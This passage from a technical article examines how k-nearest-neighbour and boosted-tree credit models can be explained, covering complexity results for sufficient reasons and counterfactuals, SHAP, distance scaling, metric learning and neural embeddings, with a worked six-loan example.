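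The k-NN model predicts "repaid", and neither feature alone is sufficient for that prediction. The label would change with 5 years in the job and an income below 1.5, or with an income of 5 and fewer than 3.25 years in the job. The smallest sufficient reason is therefore both features together, so the applicant learns nothing new from it.

The counterfactual is more informative. For k-NN to predict "defaulted" with k = 3, two defaulters must be closer to the applicant than at least two of the three who repaid. There are three pairs of defaulters and three pairs of repayers, which gives nine combinations to try. Under Euclidean distance, the points equally far from two cases form a straight line, so each comparison is a simple inequality:

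- D is closer than B when 2 × income + years is below 12.
- E is closer than B when income + 2 × years is below 11.5.

In the best of the nine combinations, D and E are closer than both B and F. The nearest point that satisfies this is where the two lines cross, at an income of 4.17 and 3.67 years in the job, which is 1.57 from the applicant's actual position. Just past that point, D and E replace B and C as voters and outvote A.

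Neither D nor E voted on the real application, so someone who read only the list of A, B and C could not tell that the applicant was closest to being refused because of D and E. This is good evidence for the sceptics, because the list leaves this out even in a model with only two features and three neighbours.

### How hard these reasons are to find

With two features, the lender can find these answers by hand. To describe how hard this becomes with many features, researchers sort problems into complexity classes. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in time that grows as some fixed power of the input size. It is in NP if a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes" answer, although finding that evidence may take very long, and in coNP if the same is true for a "no" answer. For a problem in $\Sigma_2^p$, even checking the evidence for a "yes" can require solving a coNP problem.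 A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in it. No fast general method is known for any problem that is complete for NP, coNP or $\Sigma_2^p$, and most researchers believe that none exists.

A single input that agrees on the chosen features but gets a different label is enough to refute a sufficient reason. Confirming one is harder because it may require checking every combination of the remaining features, and 50 yes-or-no features have about $10^{15}$ combinations.

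Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, asked the same questions about tree ensembles, including boosted trees. For yes-or-no features, the results match those of Barceló and colleagues for k-NN with k of 3 or more:

| Question | k-NN, k ≥ 3 | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a counterfactual within a given number of changes? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
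| Is there a sufficient reason of at most a given size? | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |

So k-NN loses its apparent advantage when the explanation must be in terms of features. A single decision tree is easier to explain than either k-NN or boosted trees, because the first two questions are in P for a single tree and the third is NP-complete.

Both models have easier special cases:

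| Question | k-NN, yes-or-no features, k = 1 | k-NN, Euclidean distance, fixed k | Fixed number of trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | P |
| Is there a counterfactual within a given distance? | NP-complete | P | P |
| Is there a sufficient reason of at most a given size? | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-hard |

(NP-hard means at least as hard as anything in NP.)

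With k = 1, a sufficient reason is simple to check. The program keeps the chosen features fixed, copies the remaining values from each stored case with the opposite label, and sees whether the prediction changes. If it never does, no other values for the remaining features will change it either. With k = 3, an input has to be close to two opposing cases at once, so copying values from either one may not be enough to change the prediction.

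Euclidean distance makes the smallest counterfactual easier to find because the boundaries between cases are straight lines, as in the lender's calculation. With more features, the boundaries become flat surfaces, and standard optimisation methods can quickly find the nearest point that satisfies the corresponding linear inequalities. Under Manhattan distance, the boundaries bend, and finding the smallest counterfactual is NP-complete again, even with only k + 1 stored cases. A lender that switched from Euclidean to Manhattan distance might see little change in its predictions but would find them much harder to explain.

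Even with k fixed, the method can need a lot of computation because it tries every combination of opposing cases. With 500 repaid loans and 500 defaults, there are about 62 million combinations for k = 3 and 2.6 trillion for k = 5. A good program could skip most of them, but Barceló and colleagues show that, under widely held assumptions, no method can altogether avoid a steep rise in computation as k grows.

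Ensembles with few trees are similarly easy, because a program can go through every combination of one leaf from each tree. This doesn't help with ordinary boosted models, since scikit-learn's default of 100 trees with up to 8 leaves each can have around $10^{90}$ combinations. Making the trees smaller doesn't remove the difficulty either. Bassan and colleagues suggest using a few deep trees, although accurate boosted models are usually built from many shallow ones.

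These results are about the worst case. Bassan and colleagues distinguish interpretability in this computational sense from whether a person understands the explanation. A smallest sufficient reason could be quick to compute but still contain 40 features. The neighbour log is still a record of the vote, and the results show only that the best feature-based reason can't always be computed quickly from that record.

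### Why SHAP is fast for a score and slow for a label

Bassan and colleagues also prove that computing SHAP values for tree ensembles is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem. This seems to contradict TreeSHAP, which computes exact values for hundreds of trees in moments.

The two results concern different outputs. TreeSHAP explains the score, which is a sum over trees, so it can handle one tree at a time, as *Linear TreeShap* (2022) says all current ensemble algorithms do. Bassan and colleagues' result is about the label, which comes from comparing that sum with a threshold and so is not itself a sum over trees.

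Suppose the lender's boosted model outputs 1 for "repaid" and 0 for "defaulted", with the six loans as background. The model predicts "repaid" only for B and F, so its average prediction is 1/3. Knowing that the applicant's income is 5 leaves this average unchanged, but knowing that they have 5 years in the job lowers it to 0, whatever their income.

| | Average | Years in job | Income | Result for the applicant |
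|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the score | 0.5 | −0.125 | +0.09375 | 0.46875 |
| Explaining the label | 0.333 | −0.333 | 0 | 0 (defaulted) |

Income raises the score but can't change the label, so the explanation of the label assigns it no importance. Explaining each tree separately can't show this, because a tree's effect on the label depends on how close the other trees bring the total to 0.5.

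Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, confirm the split for interventional SHAP. It takes polynomial time when the trees' outputs add up to a number and is at least NP-hard when they decide a class. They also show that conditional SHAP, which handles unknown features more strictly by averaging only over background cases that match the known features exactly, is NP-hard even for one decision tree when the data come from a finite dataset.

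The lender will report the score attribution, because that is the one it can compute. This is reasonable as long as the lender doesn't imply in its letter that each listed feature could have changed the decision. An applicant who reads that income helped by 0.094 might reasonably think that more income would have helped further, but in this model it wouldn't.

### Solvers in practice

Barceló and colleagues themselves offer one reply to the pessimistic results. Problems that are hard in the worst case are often manageable in practice, and decades of work have gone into solvers, general programs for searching through huge numbers of combinations. They ran two types of solver, and some faster methods for the easy cases, on an ordinary laptop. They report finding explanations in under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of points, although in their results section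 they claim only "up to a thousand points".

Their example is an image of a handwritten 4. A 1-NN classifier, trained on 4s and 9s, labels it correctly because the nearest training image is also a 4. The smallest counterfactual changes 13 of the 784 pixels, after which the nearest image is a 9. Those pixels are where the two digits differ in structure. They explain the label more specifically than the neighbour alone, which would leave the viewer to guess which parts of the image led to it.

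All of these tests used k = 1. With k of 3 or more, checking a sufficient reason for yes-or-no features is in a harder complexity class, and the team didn't test whether solvers can still handle it. A lender's dataset of a million loans would also be far larger than any they tried, but its small number of features would help. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are only about a million possible combinations of answers, so a program could classify them all.

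### Turning the vote into feature shares

Another reply is to give k-NN feature attributions like those boosted trees already have. Without a shortcut like TreeSHAP's, SHAP has to run the classifier many times on altered inputs. This works poorly for k-NN because its predicted label usually stays the same when a single feature changes.

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, get around this by rewriting k-NN as a small neural network that always gives the same label. The network needs no training. Its first layer compares the new case $x$ with every pair of one repaid case $u_i$ and one defaulted case $u_j$:

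$$z_{ij} = 2\,(u_i - u_j)^\top \left(x - \frac{u_i + u_j}{2}\right)$$

This equals the squared distance to the defaulted case minus the squared distance to the repaid one, so it is positive when the repaid case is closer. With $k = 2q - 1$, the next layer takes the q-th largest value for each defaulted case, and the last layer takes the q-th smallest of the results. For the lender, k is 3 and q is 2:

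| Defaulted case | Compared with A | Compared with B | Compared with F | Second largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 8 | 5 | −16 | 5 |
| D | 15 | 12 | −9 | 12 |
| E | 24 | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The second smallest number in the last column is 12, and because it is positive, the network predicts "repaid". The 12 comes from comparing D, the second-nearest defaulter, with B, the second-nearest repayer. The class whose second-nearest case is closer wins the vote.

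This output changes smoothly with the features, unlike a vote count of two to one, so it can be divided among them. The simplest division uses only B and D. On income, the applicant differs from D by 4 and from B by 0, which gives 4² − 0² = +16. On years, the applicant differs from D by 0 and from B by 2, which gives 0² − 2² = −4. The total is 12. Income is therefore the reason for "repaid", and years in the job counted slightly against it.

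The full method has two settings that change these numbers. One spreads the credit over several cases around the q-th in each class, so the explanation doesn't depend on a single pair. The other moves the reference point from the midpoint between the two cases towards the average of the data. If the second setting has its recommended value of 0.8 and we still use only B and D, income gets about +13.3 and years −3.5, which no longer add up to 12. The lender would have to record both settings, just as it has to record the baseline for SHAP.

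Bley and colleagues tested the method by removing features in order of their supposed importance and measuring how soon the predicted label changed. They replaced each removed feature with values that were plausible given the rest. The score runs from −1 to 1, and lower is better because removing the features that matter should change the label quickly. For k-NN, the method beat SHAP and a simpler technique that removes one feature at a time on 9 of 11 datasets. SHAP scored best on the other two, about cars and rice.

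| Dataset | One feature at a time | SHAP | Bley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 0.880 | 0.850 | 0.189 |
| Breast images | 0.718 | 0.728 | 0.267 |
| Diabetes risk | 0.517 | 0.413 | 0.278 |
| Raisins | 0.705 | 0.632 | 0.623 |
| Car evaluation | 0.222 | 0.067 | 0.111 |

The gains on images are large, and the method takes only about as much computation as two ordinary predictions. Some other margins, such as the one for raisins, are small enough to be due to chance. SHAP was also at a disadvantage because it used only 10 random orders of features per prediction. Using more would presumably have made it slower but more accurate.

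This is a good answer to the complaint that k-NN can't show which features mattered. But the attribution is post-hoc, as TreeSHAP's is. Although the network reproduces the labels exactly, the lender's program never computed the 16 and the −4 when it counted votes. The attribution also depends on a case that didn't vote. The losing class's q-th nearest case is always outside the k neighbours, because otherwise that class would have won. Here that case is D, so the lender can produce this explanation only if it keeps the data or logs more than the three voters.

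## When the distance is scaled or weighted

Before the lender compared anyone, it had already decided that a point of income and a year in the job count equally. Suppose it counts differences in years in the job three times over instead:

| Applicant | Outcome | Distance, equal weights | Distance, years × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | repaid | 1 | 1 |
| B | repaid | 2 | 6 |
| C | defaulted | 3 | 3 |
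| D | defaulted | 4 | 4 |
| E | defaulted | 5 | 12.4 |
| F | repaid | 5 | 12.4 |

B drops from second nearest to fourth, D takes the third vote, and the prediction changes to "defaulted". A log of either vote would be faithful and would include the distance function used, but not the lender's reason for choosing it.

### Every distance contains weights

The lender can't avoid choosing a scale for each feature, because a distance adds up differences in unlike things, and their units determine how much each difference counts. If the lender recorded time in the job in months instead of years and left income unchanged, each difference in time would count 12 times as much. scikit-learn's *Importance of Feature Scaling* uses a set of wines with one chemical measurement that runs from 0 to 1,000 and another that runs from 1 to 10. Without rescaling, the second has little effect on k-NN's predictions,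 and the scaled and unscaled versions are "completely different models". Units barely affect boosted trees, because a test for more than 6 years separates the same people as a test for more than 72 months.

The usual remedy is to divide each feature by some measure of its spread. There are several standard measures, and they disagree about the six loans:

| Scaling | Weight of years relative to income | Voters | Prediction |
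|---|---|---|---|
| None (0–10 scales) | 1 | A, B, C | Repaid |
| Divide by the range | 0.88 | A, B, C | Repaid |
| Divide by the standard deviation | 1.11 | A, B, C | Repaid |
| Divide by the interquartile range | 3 | A, C, D | Defaulted |
| None, with time in months | 12 | A, C, D | Defaulted |

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the data. Here it is 6 for income and 2 for years in the job, so routinely scaling by it could produce the factor of three without anyone having decided how much job tenure should matter.

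van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased mixed variables distance*, simulated how much features of different shapes contribute after scaling. With 500 cases and division by the range, the average difference between two cases was 0.49 on a feature with two peaks and 0.09 on a strongly skewed one. Division by the interquartile range reversed the order, to 0.50 and 1.49. The standard deviation was more even-handed but still gave the skewed feature less influence. They recommend dividing each feature by its own average difference, so that all features contribute equally on average. For the lender this gives years a weight of 1.17, and A, B and C keep their votes.

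That is a sensible default for exploring data, which is what van de Velden and colleagues had in mind. It's less obviously right for prediction, because it gives irrelevant features the same influence as relevant ones. Parikh, Rudin and Volfovsky (2018), in *MALTS*, call this the toenail problem. Enough irrelevant features, such as toenail length, can together outweigh the relevant ones.

Categorical features need their own distance rule. If the lender adds loan purpose as a feature, the simplest rule counts a difference of 0 when two purposes match and 1 when they don't. With three equally common purposes, the average difference between two random applicants is 0.67, compared with 0.19 in the simulation for a bell-shaped numerical feature divided by its range. Purpose would therefore dominate the distance by default.

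A subtler rule, the value difference metric, treats two categories as close if cases in them tend to have the same label. In the version that Wilson and Martinez, in *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions*, describe, the distance between categories $u$ and $v$ is

$$\sum_{c} \left| P(c \mid u) - P(c \mid v) \right|^{q}$$

where $P(c \mid u)$ is the share of training cases in category $u$ that have label $c$, and $q$ is usually 1 or 2. If 80% of car loans, 75% of home loans and 40% of business loans were repaid, then with $q = 1$ a car loan is 0.1 from a home loan and 0.8 from a business loan. This is already a learned distance. Correcting the outcome of one business loan would slightly change the distance between every business loan and every other kind.

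The handling of missing values can also change the prediction. One of Wilson and Martinez's rules assigns the largest possible difference when a value is unknown. If B's years in the job were missing, this rule would put B at distance 10 on the lender's scale, and the applicant would be refused. Filling the gap with the average of the other five loans, which is 5, would make B identical to the applicant, and the prediction would be "repaid".

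### Reading a weighted distance

With one weight per feature, the squared distance is still a sum with one term for each feature:

$$d(q, x)^2 = \sum_f w_f^2\,(q_f - x_f)^2$$

The weight multiplies the difference, so a weight of three on years multiplies the squared difference by nine. B's squared distance becomes 0 for income plus 36 for years, and D's is 16 for income plus 0 for years. B therefore lost its vote only because of years in the job.

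The log should keep the unweighted differences and the weights in separate columns, along with the scaling method and the numbers it produced, so that an auditor can try other weights. If years have weight $w$, B's squared distance is $4w^2$ and D's is always 16, so D is closer than B once $w$ exceeds 2. E and F are not closer than C at any positive weight. The applicant gets the loan if years count up to twice as much as income and is refused if they count for more. In a dispute, that threshold is probably more useful than the list of neighbours.

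The feature attribution that Bley and colleagues derived for k-NN changes in the same way. In its simplest form, tripling years multiplies their contribution by nine, from −4 to −36, and leaves income at +16. The attribution then correctly identifies years as the reason for the refusal, but it doesn't show whether the factor of nine is justified.

In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler attribution. For each feature, they take the average distance to the nearest cases of the other class and subtract the average distance to the nearest cases of the predicted class. With three loans from each class and years tripled, the prediction "defaulted" gets +2 from years and −2 from income. These shares sum to zero even though the vote was two to one, partly because the averages include loans E and F, which didn't vote. In their tests on three kinds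 of model, the k-NN attributions were also the least stable on average when the input changed slightly. Bley and colleagues' version seems better to log.

### Distances with cross terms

A more flexible distance uses a matrix $M$ of weights, with one row and one column per feature:

$$d(x, y)^2 = (x-y)^\top M (x-y) = \sum_j \sum_k M_{jk}\,(x_j - y_j)(x_k - y_k)$$

The diagonal entries are weights on the squared differences, and the off-diagonal entries produce cross terms, which depend on two features. Income usually rises with time in the job, so a lender might want to discount differences that follow this trend. It could set the diagonal entries to 1 and the others to −0.8. E has 3 points less income than the new applicant and 4 years less in the job, so E's squared distance is 9 + 16 − 2 × 0.8 × 12 = 5.8. The distance falls from 5 to about 2.4, and E is now nearer than C.

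How much of the 5.8 is due to income? Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, answered this for distances from an average, in order to explain why a case is unusual. Their formula works for any two points:

$$\phi_k = (x_k - y_k) \sum_j M_{jk}\,(x_j - y_j)$$

They proved that this is the exact Shapley value when an excluded feature counts as having no difference, so it can be computed without going through every subset. It splits each cross term equally between its two features. For E, income gets 9 − 9.6 = −0.6 and years get 16 − 9.6 = 6.4. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (2026) extends the same split to curves measured over time.

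Income's share is negative because, given the gap in years, the gap in income makes E more typical of the trend and so more similar to the applicant. The arithmetic is correct, but I wouldn't expect a rejected applicant to accept that a difference in income makes two people more alike.

For a matrix distance, the log has to include the whole matrix and the signed differences, because the sign of a cross term depends on whether the two features differ in the same direction. With 20 features, the matrix has 210 distinct entries, instead of 20 weights.

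### Fitting the weights to past outcomes

So far the lender has chosen its weights by hand or by formula. It could instead look for weights that tend to give past applicants neighbours with the same outcome as their own.

The obvious way is to predict each past loan from the others and count the errors. This count is awkward to minimise, because a small change in a weight usually does nothing and then suddenly flips a vote. Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues, in *Neighbourhood Components Analysis*, replace the vote with a lottery in which each training case $i$ picks one other case $j$ at random, with nearer cases more likely:

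$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert Ax_i - Ax_j \rVert^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert Ax_i - Ax_k \rVert^2)}$$

The matrix $A$ stretches and rotates the data, which is equivalent to using $M = A^\top A$ in the earlier formula. If $A$ is diagonal, it only stretches, and its entries are ordinary weights. The method adjusts $A$ to maximise the expected number of cases that pick someone with their own label:

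$$f(A) = \sum_i \sum_{j:\, y_j = y_i} p_{ij}$$

This measure changes smoothly with the weights, so a computer can improve them in small steps. On six datasets, the resulting distance was consistently at least as accurate as other matrix distances. Goldberger and colleagues reported never seeing the method fit the training data too closely, though *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* (2018) lists this as a possible problem.

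The climb can also stop at different places depending on where it starts. When the overall scale of $A$ is very large, only each loan's single nearest neighbour counts. That neighbour has the same label for four of the six loans when the relative weight of years is below 0.71 or between 0.87 and 1.41, but for only three when it is between 0.71 and 0.87. An auditor who wants to reproduce the fit therefore needs the starting point as well as the data.

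Large margin nearest neighbour, from Weinberger and Saul (2009), in *Distance Metric Learning for Large Margin Nearest Neighbor Classification*, avoids these false peaks. It first gives each training case a few target neighbours, normally the nearest cases with the same label under plain Euclidean distance. It then minimises

$$(1-\mu) \sum_{i,j} d_M(x_i, x_j)^2 + \mu \sum_{i,j}\ \sum_{l:\, y_l \neq y_i} \big[\,1 + d_M(x_i, x_j)^2 - d_M(x_i, x_l)^2\,\big]_+$$

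where $j$ runs over the targets of $i$, and $[z]_+$ is $z$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The first part pulls targets closer. The second pushes away impostors, which are cases with a different label that are nearer than a target or only slightly farther away. The setting $\mu$ balances the two, and 0.5 worked well.

Suppose each case has one target, and D's is E, at a squared distance of 17. A repaid, but its squared distance from D is only 9, so A is an impostor and adds 1 + 17 − 9 = 9 to the second sum. E differs from D mainly in years, so lowering the weight on years brings E closer to D without changing A's distance, and the penalty disappears at a weight of about 0.66. The method balances many such penalties at once. As a function of $M$, the total has no local minimum above its global minimum, which makes the fit easier to reproduce.

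The targets still depend on the lender's original scaling. On the lender's 0–10 scales, C's target is D, but if the lender first divided each feature by its range, C's target would be E. *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data* (2013) calls the method "very sensitive" to how well Euclidean distance picks the targets.

Both methods usually produce a full matrix. Parikh and colleagues wanted distances that people could read, so for numerical features they allow only one stretch per feature. Their method, matching after learning to stretch (MALTS), estimates the effect of a treatment by comparing treated people with similar untreated ones. It chooses the stretches so that, within each group, the outcomes of nearby people predict one another well. The stretches for irrelevant features shrink towards zero. In a simulation with 15 relevant and 25 irrelevant features,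 MALTS beat the other matching methods and roughly equalled two flexible but uninterpretable methods. This is encouraging for a lender that would rather log 20 weights than 210, although the simulation measured treatment effects, not the accuracy of a vote among neighbours.

A more recent proposal measures similarity by how much each feature contributes to the prediction. In *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, Lemaire and Clérot (2026) use a weighted naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that adds up separate evidence from each feature. They show that a distance based on this evidence equals the Manhattan distance between two cases' Shapley values. Two applicants are then close if their features contribute similarly to the prediction, even if the raw values differ. The distance still has one term per feature, so it would fit easily into a neighbour log.

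### Deleting a case when the weights are fitted

Fitting the weights to the data makes k-NN more accurate but weakens the deletion test, which was one of the best arguments for the neighbour log. The test removes a case without changing the distance function, even though the fitted weights depend partly on that case.

Suppose the lender considers only two weights for years, 1 and 3. It predicts each past loan from the others with k = 3 and picks the weight that gets more of them right, or 1 if they tie. With all six loans, a weight of 3 gets three right and a weight of 1 gets two. The lender therefore uses 3 and refuses the new applicant. The next table compares the deletion test with actually refitting the model:

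| Deleted loan | Prediction, weight kept at 3 | Refitted weight | Prediction after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Defaulted | 1 | Defaulted |
| B | Defaulted | 1 | Defaulted |
| C | Repaid | 1 | Repaid |
| D | Repaid | 1 | Repaid |
| E | Defaulted | 1 | Repaid |
| F | Defaulted | 3 | Defaulted |

The test fails for E, which didn't vote and is tied for the farthest from the applicant. E was one of the three loans classified correctly with the weight of 3, and without E the two weights are equally accurate. Correcting E's label to "repaid" has the same effect. With a fixed distance, the lender could dismiss a mistake about E immediately, but now it has to refit the weights first. The exact Shapley values for training cases also assume a fixed distance, because they take the ranking by distance as given.

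One loan in a million would rarely move a weight this much. But a very small change can swap two nearly tied neighbours, and a correction to thousands of records could move the weights noticeably.

Plain scaling has a milder version of the problem, because deleting a case can change an interquartile range, although relabelling one doesn't. Without E, the relative weight of years would fall from 3 to about 1.8 (taking the quartiles as the medians of the lower and upper halves), and B would vote again.

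MALTS can avoid this problem by learning the weights on one set of cases and finding the neighbours in another, so that deleting a neighbour can't affect the weights. In their experiments, however, Parikh and colleagues used each fifth of the data in turn to set the weights and averaged the results, so every case had some influence. For clean deletion tests, the lender would have to split its loans once and keep that split, which would leave fewer potential neighbours. *Double Variable Importance Matching to Estimate Distinct Causal Effects on Event Probability* (2026), for instance, used 7,000 of its 20,000 simulated cases for fitting and had 13,000 left to match.

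Boosted trees have essentially the same problem, because their labels also choose the splits. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2024) points out that, for this reason, the standard formulas for a training case's influence don't carry over directly from ordinary k-NN to trees. They don't carry over directly to k-NN with fitted weights either.

| | k-NN, fixed distance | k-NN, fitted distance | Boosted trees, squared error |
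|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a weight | k | k | Usually all |
| Size of the weights | 1/k each | 1/k each | Unequal, sometimes negative |
| What else the labels determine | Nothing | The distance | The splits |
| To test a corrected label | Recount | Refit and recount | Refit |

Holding the distance fixed in k-NN is like holding the splits fixed in boosted trees, as AXIL does. k-NN explanations are still much easier to read, because they have k equal, positive weights instead of a million unequal ones. But once the distance is fitted, a neighbour log is no better than an explanation of boosted trees at showing what would have happened without a given case.

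### Choosing weights to get a convenient answer

An operator who wanted to refuse the new applicant could triple the weight on years and produce a tidy log with two defaulters. More features would make this easier, because the operator could often bring a chosen past case to the front of the list by putting nearly all the weight on a feature where that case matches the applicant exactly.

The crudest manipulation is to use a special distance for one applicant. This is easy to catch if every log entry includes the version of the distance used, because that applicant's entry will differ from the others. To stop the lender from backdating a version, an auditor could require it to publish a commitment to the weights before it makes any decisions, as a search operator can do for an index.

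It's harder to catch a lender that uses one distance for everybody but chose it because of the results it gave. Some trial and error is legitimate. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) recommends looking at the neighbours of wrongly predicted validation cases for clues to a better distance. A lender doing this might try dozens of distances, and the log would contain only the last.

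*A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (2018) checks conclusions with "hacking intervals", the range of results that an analyst could get from any reasonable set of choices. In matching studies, the range is sometimes narrow, which strengthens the conclusion, and sometimes very wide. The lender can run a similar check by repeating each decision under every defensible weighting. If the auditor accepts any relative weight for years between 0.5 and 2, the new applicant gets the loan under all of them, and a refusal based on a weight of 3 needs a special justification. If the auditor accepts weights up to 4, the decision depends on which weight the lender chooses, and the lender should record that in the log.

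The lender's natural defence is that its weighting is more accurate, but that depends on k. With k = 3, the weight of 3 got three past loans right and equal weights got two. With k = 1, the weight of 3 got three right and equal weights got four. Six loans are too few to decide between the weightings, and a lender who chooses k after seeing the results could defend either. The auditor should therefore fix k and the measure of accuracy first, then compare the weightings on loans that weren't used to choose them. The auditor should also check how many decisions change, and for whom. If tripling the weight on years mostly leads to rejections of people who recently changed jobs, and doesn't improve predictions on the unseen loans, the lender can't defend it as more accurate.

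## When the distance is learned by a neural network

The lender can log 20 feature weights, or even a matrix with 210 entries, and an auditor can use them to work out why one applicant ranked ahead of another. A neural network can also compute the distance, but it may have millions of weights, and nobody can work out the reason for a ranking by reading them.

The network turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the classifier runs k-NN on the embeddings instead of the original features. The embedding usually comes from the last layer before the output of a network trained to predict the labels. According to Poché and colleagues, this appeals to people who want to explain a network because distances between raw features only describe the data, while distances between embeddings reflect how the model processes the data.

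A very small network is enough to show what happens to the log. Suppose the lender's network has two hidden units and outputs a single number, $z$:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2 \times \text{income} - \text{years})$$

$$h_2 = \max(0,\ 3 \times \text{income} - 4 \times \text{years})$$

$$z = h_1 - 3h_2$$

The new applicant has 5 on both scales, so $h_1$ is 5, $h_2$ is 0 and $z$ is 5. The distance between two applicants is the difference between their values of $z$.

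| Applicant | Income | Years in job | Outcome | Embedding | Distance, embedding | Distance, original features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | repaid | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 7 | repaid | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 5 | defaulted | −1 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 5 | defaulted | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 1 | defaulted | −3 | 8 | 5 |
| F | 8 | 9 | repaid | 7 | 2 | 5 |

With k = 3, the voters are A, B and F, and the prediction is a unanimous "repaid". The embedding suits k-NN well. Every past applicant's nearest fellow applicant now has the same outcome, which was true of only four out of six with the original features. (The network was made to fit these loans, so this says little about new ones.)

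### The vote stays visible, the likeness doesn't

The log still proves that A, B and F cast the votes, and an auditor can use the stored embeddings to check the search. To check the embeddings themselves, the auditor also needs the network, so the log entry has to record the network's exact version.

The log no longer shows how the voters resemble the applicant. F has 3 more points of income and 4 more years in the job than the applicant, and shared last place when the lender compared the features directly. Now F shares first place, at a distance of 2 that isn't measured in income, years or anything else the applicant would recognise.

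A column of feature weights wouldn't help, because the weights can differ between applicants. One more point of income raises the new applicant's embedding by 2 but lowers C's by 7, because C's second hidden unit is active. If the new applicant had an income of 7 and still 5 years in the job, the voters would again be A, B and F. At an income of 8, the voters would be C, D and E, and the decision would change from unanimous approval to unanimous refusal. Someone reading the two log entries would see the votes change but not that a higher income had caused it.

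Deleting a case and counting the neighbours again is already a weaker test when the distance uses fitted weights. The full test is slower with a neural network, because the lender has to retrain the network without the case. Training also usually starts from random weights, so the lender would have to fix the random seed to separate the effect of the deletion from that of a different start.

### Building the vote into the network

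An ordinary classification network computes class probabilities directly from the embedding, without using any stored cases. Listing the nearest neighbours by their embeddings afterwards gives a post-hoc explanation, but doesn't make the network a k-NN classifier.

Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, closed this gap by removing the final step and letting the training cases vote instead. The probability of class $c$ is

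$$P(y = c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_i 1(y_i = c)\, w_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\lVert z - z_i \rVert^2\right)$$

where $z$ is the embedding of the new case and $z_i$ that of training case $i$. Every training case votes, but the weights fall off very fast. In the lender's example, A, B and F have weights of about 0.018 each. D comes next with about 0.00000000001, so the probability of "repaid" is practically 100%.

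On eight of nine datasets of tables, images and text, the voting network's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of an ordinary network of the same size. On 626,000 loans from the company Lending Club, for example, the voting network got 95.5% right and the ordinary one 95.6%. The exception was a dataset about types of forest, where the voting network got 76.0% right and the ordinary one 77.4%. The voting network took about 50% longer to train per pass through the data.

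The complete explanation is the full list of weights, which is too long to read. Card and colleagues therefore checked how often the nearest few cases alone would have given the same label as the full vote:

| Dataset | Nearest 1 | Nearest 10 | Nearest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| Adult incomes | 85% | 93% | 96% |
| Photos of clothing | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Programming questions | 81% | 85% | 89% |
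| Forest types | 76% | 77% | 83% |

Ten cases would be enough for nearly all the loans. For forest types, even a hundred would suggest the wrong label about one time in six. A lender could avoid the mismatch by letting only the ten nearest cases vote on the prediction, as Boström did with random forests.

The log should keep the raw weights as well as each case's share of the vote. Shares always add up to 100%, so they look just as convincing when every past case is far away. In one of Card and colleagues' examples, the network correctly labelled a pair of wide-legged trousers, but the nearest training images had low weights because most trousers in the data had narrow legs. Card and colleagues suggest adding up the raw weights for the predicted class and comparing the total with those of held-out cases. An unusually low total is a reason to distrust the prediction. The log can then flag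 applicants unlike anyone the lender has seen.

It doesn't explain why the network treats the examples as similar, though. Card and colleagues concede that it is "still difficult to explain *why* the model has weighted the training instances" the way it has.

### What the learned distance buys

Plain k-NN came last on TabArena, so a lender might accept a distance it couldn't interpret if that made k-NN predict as well as boosted trees. Two designs for tabular data have reached that level.

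*Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2024) presents ModernNCA, an update of neighbourhood components analysis, the method that learns a matrix by picking a neighbour at random for each case. ModernNCA replaces the matrix with a neural network. Its prediction is a weighted average of all the training labels, much as in Card and colleagues' design, but the weights fall with the distance instead of its square. To save time, each training step compares cases with only a random sample of the data. Sampling 30% to 50% of the data also gave better predictions than using all of it.

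For an audit trail, a learned distance has an advantage over boosted trees because it gives exact, non-negative weights on the training labels, even for classification. Boosted trees trained with log-loss generally have no exact weights. With a learned distance, however, the weights are still spread over every training case.

TabR, from Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2023), in *TabR*, finds the 96 nearest training cases in the embedding space but doesn't let them vote. It works as follows:

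1. For each neighbour, the model turns the label into a list of numbers and adds a correction that depends on how the neighbour's embedding differs from the new case's.
2. It averages these lists, giving closer neighbours more weight.
3. It adds the average to the new case's own embedding.
4. A further network turns the result into a prediction.

A log of the 96 neighbours would record the last network's inputs but not how the network turned them into a prediction. In principle, all 96 could have repaid and the model could still predict "defaulted". An auditor therefore can't check the prediction by counting the neighbours' outcomes, and would have to run the rest of the model.

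Gorishniy and colleagues report accuracy for plain k-NN and for groups of five TabR or XGBoost models with averaged predictions. These are the classification datasets:

| Dataset | k-NN | TabR | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | 83.7% | 86.5% | 86.1% |
| Adult incomes | 83.4% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Product categories | 77.4% | 83.1% | 83.2% |
| Particle physics | 66.5% | 73.3% | 72.6% |
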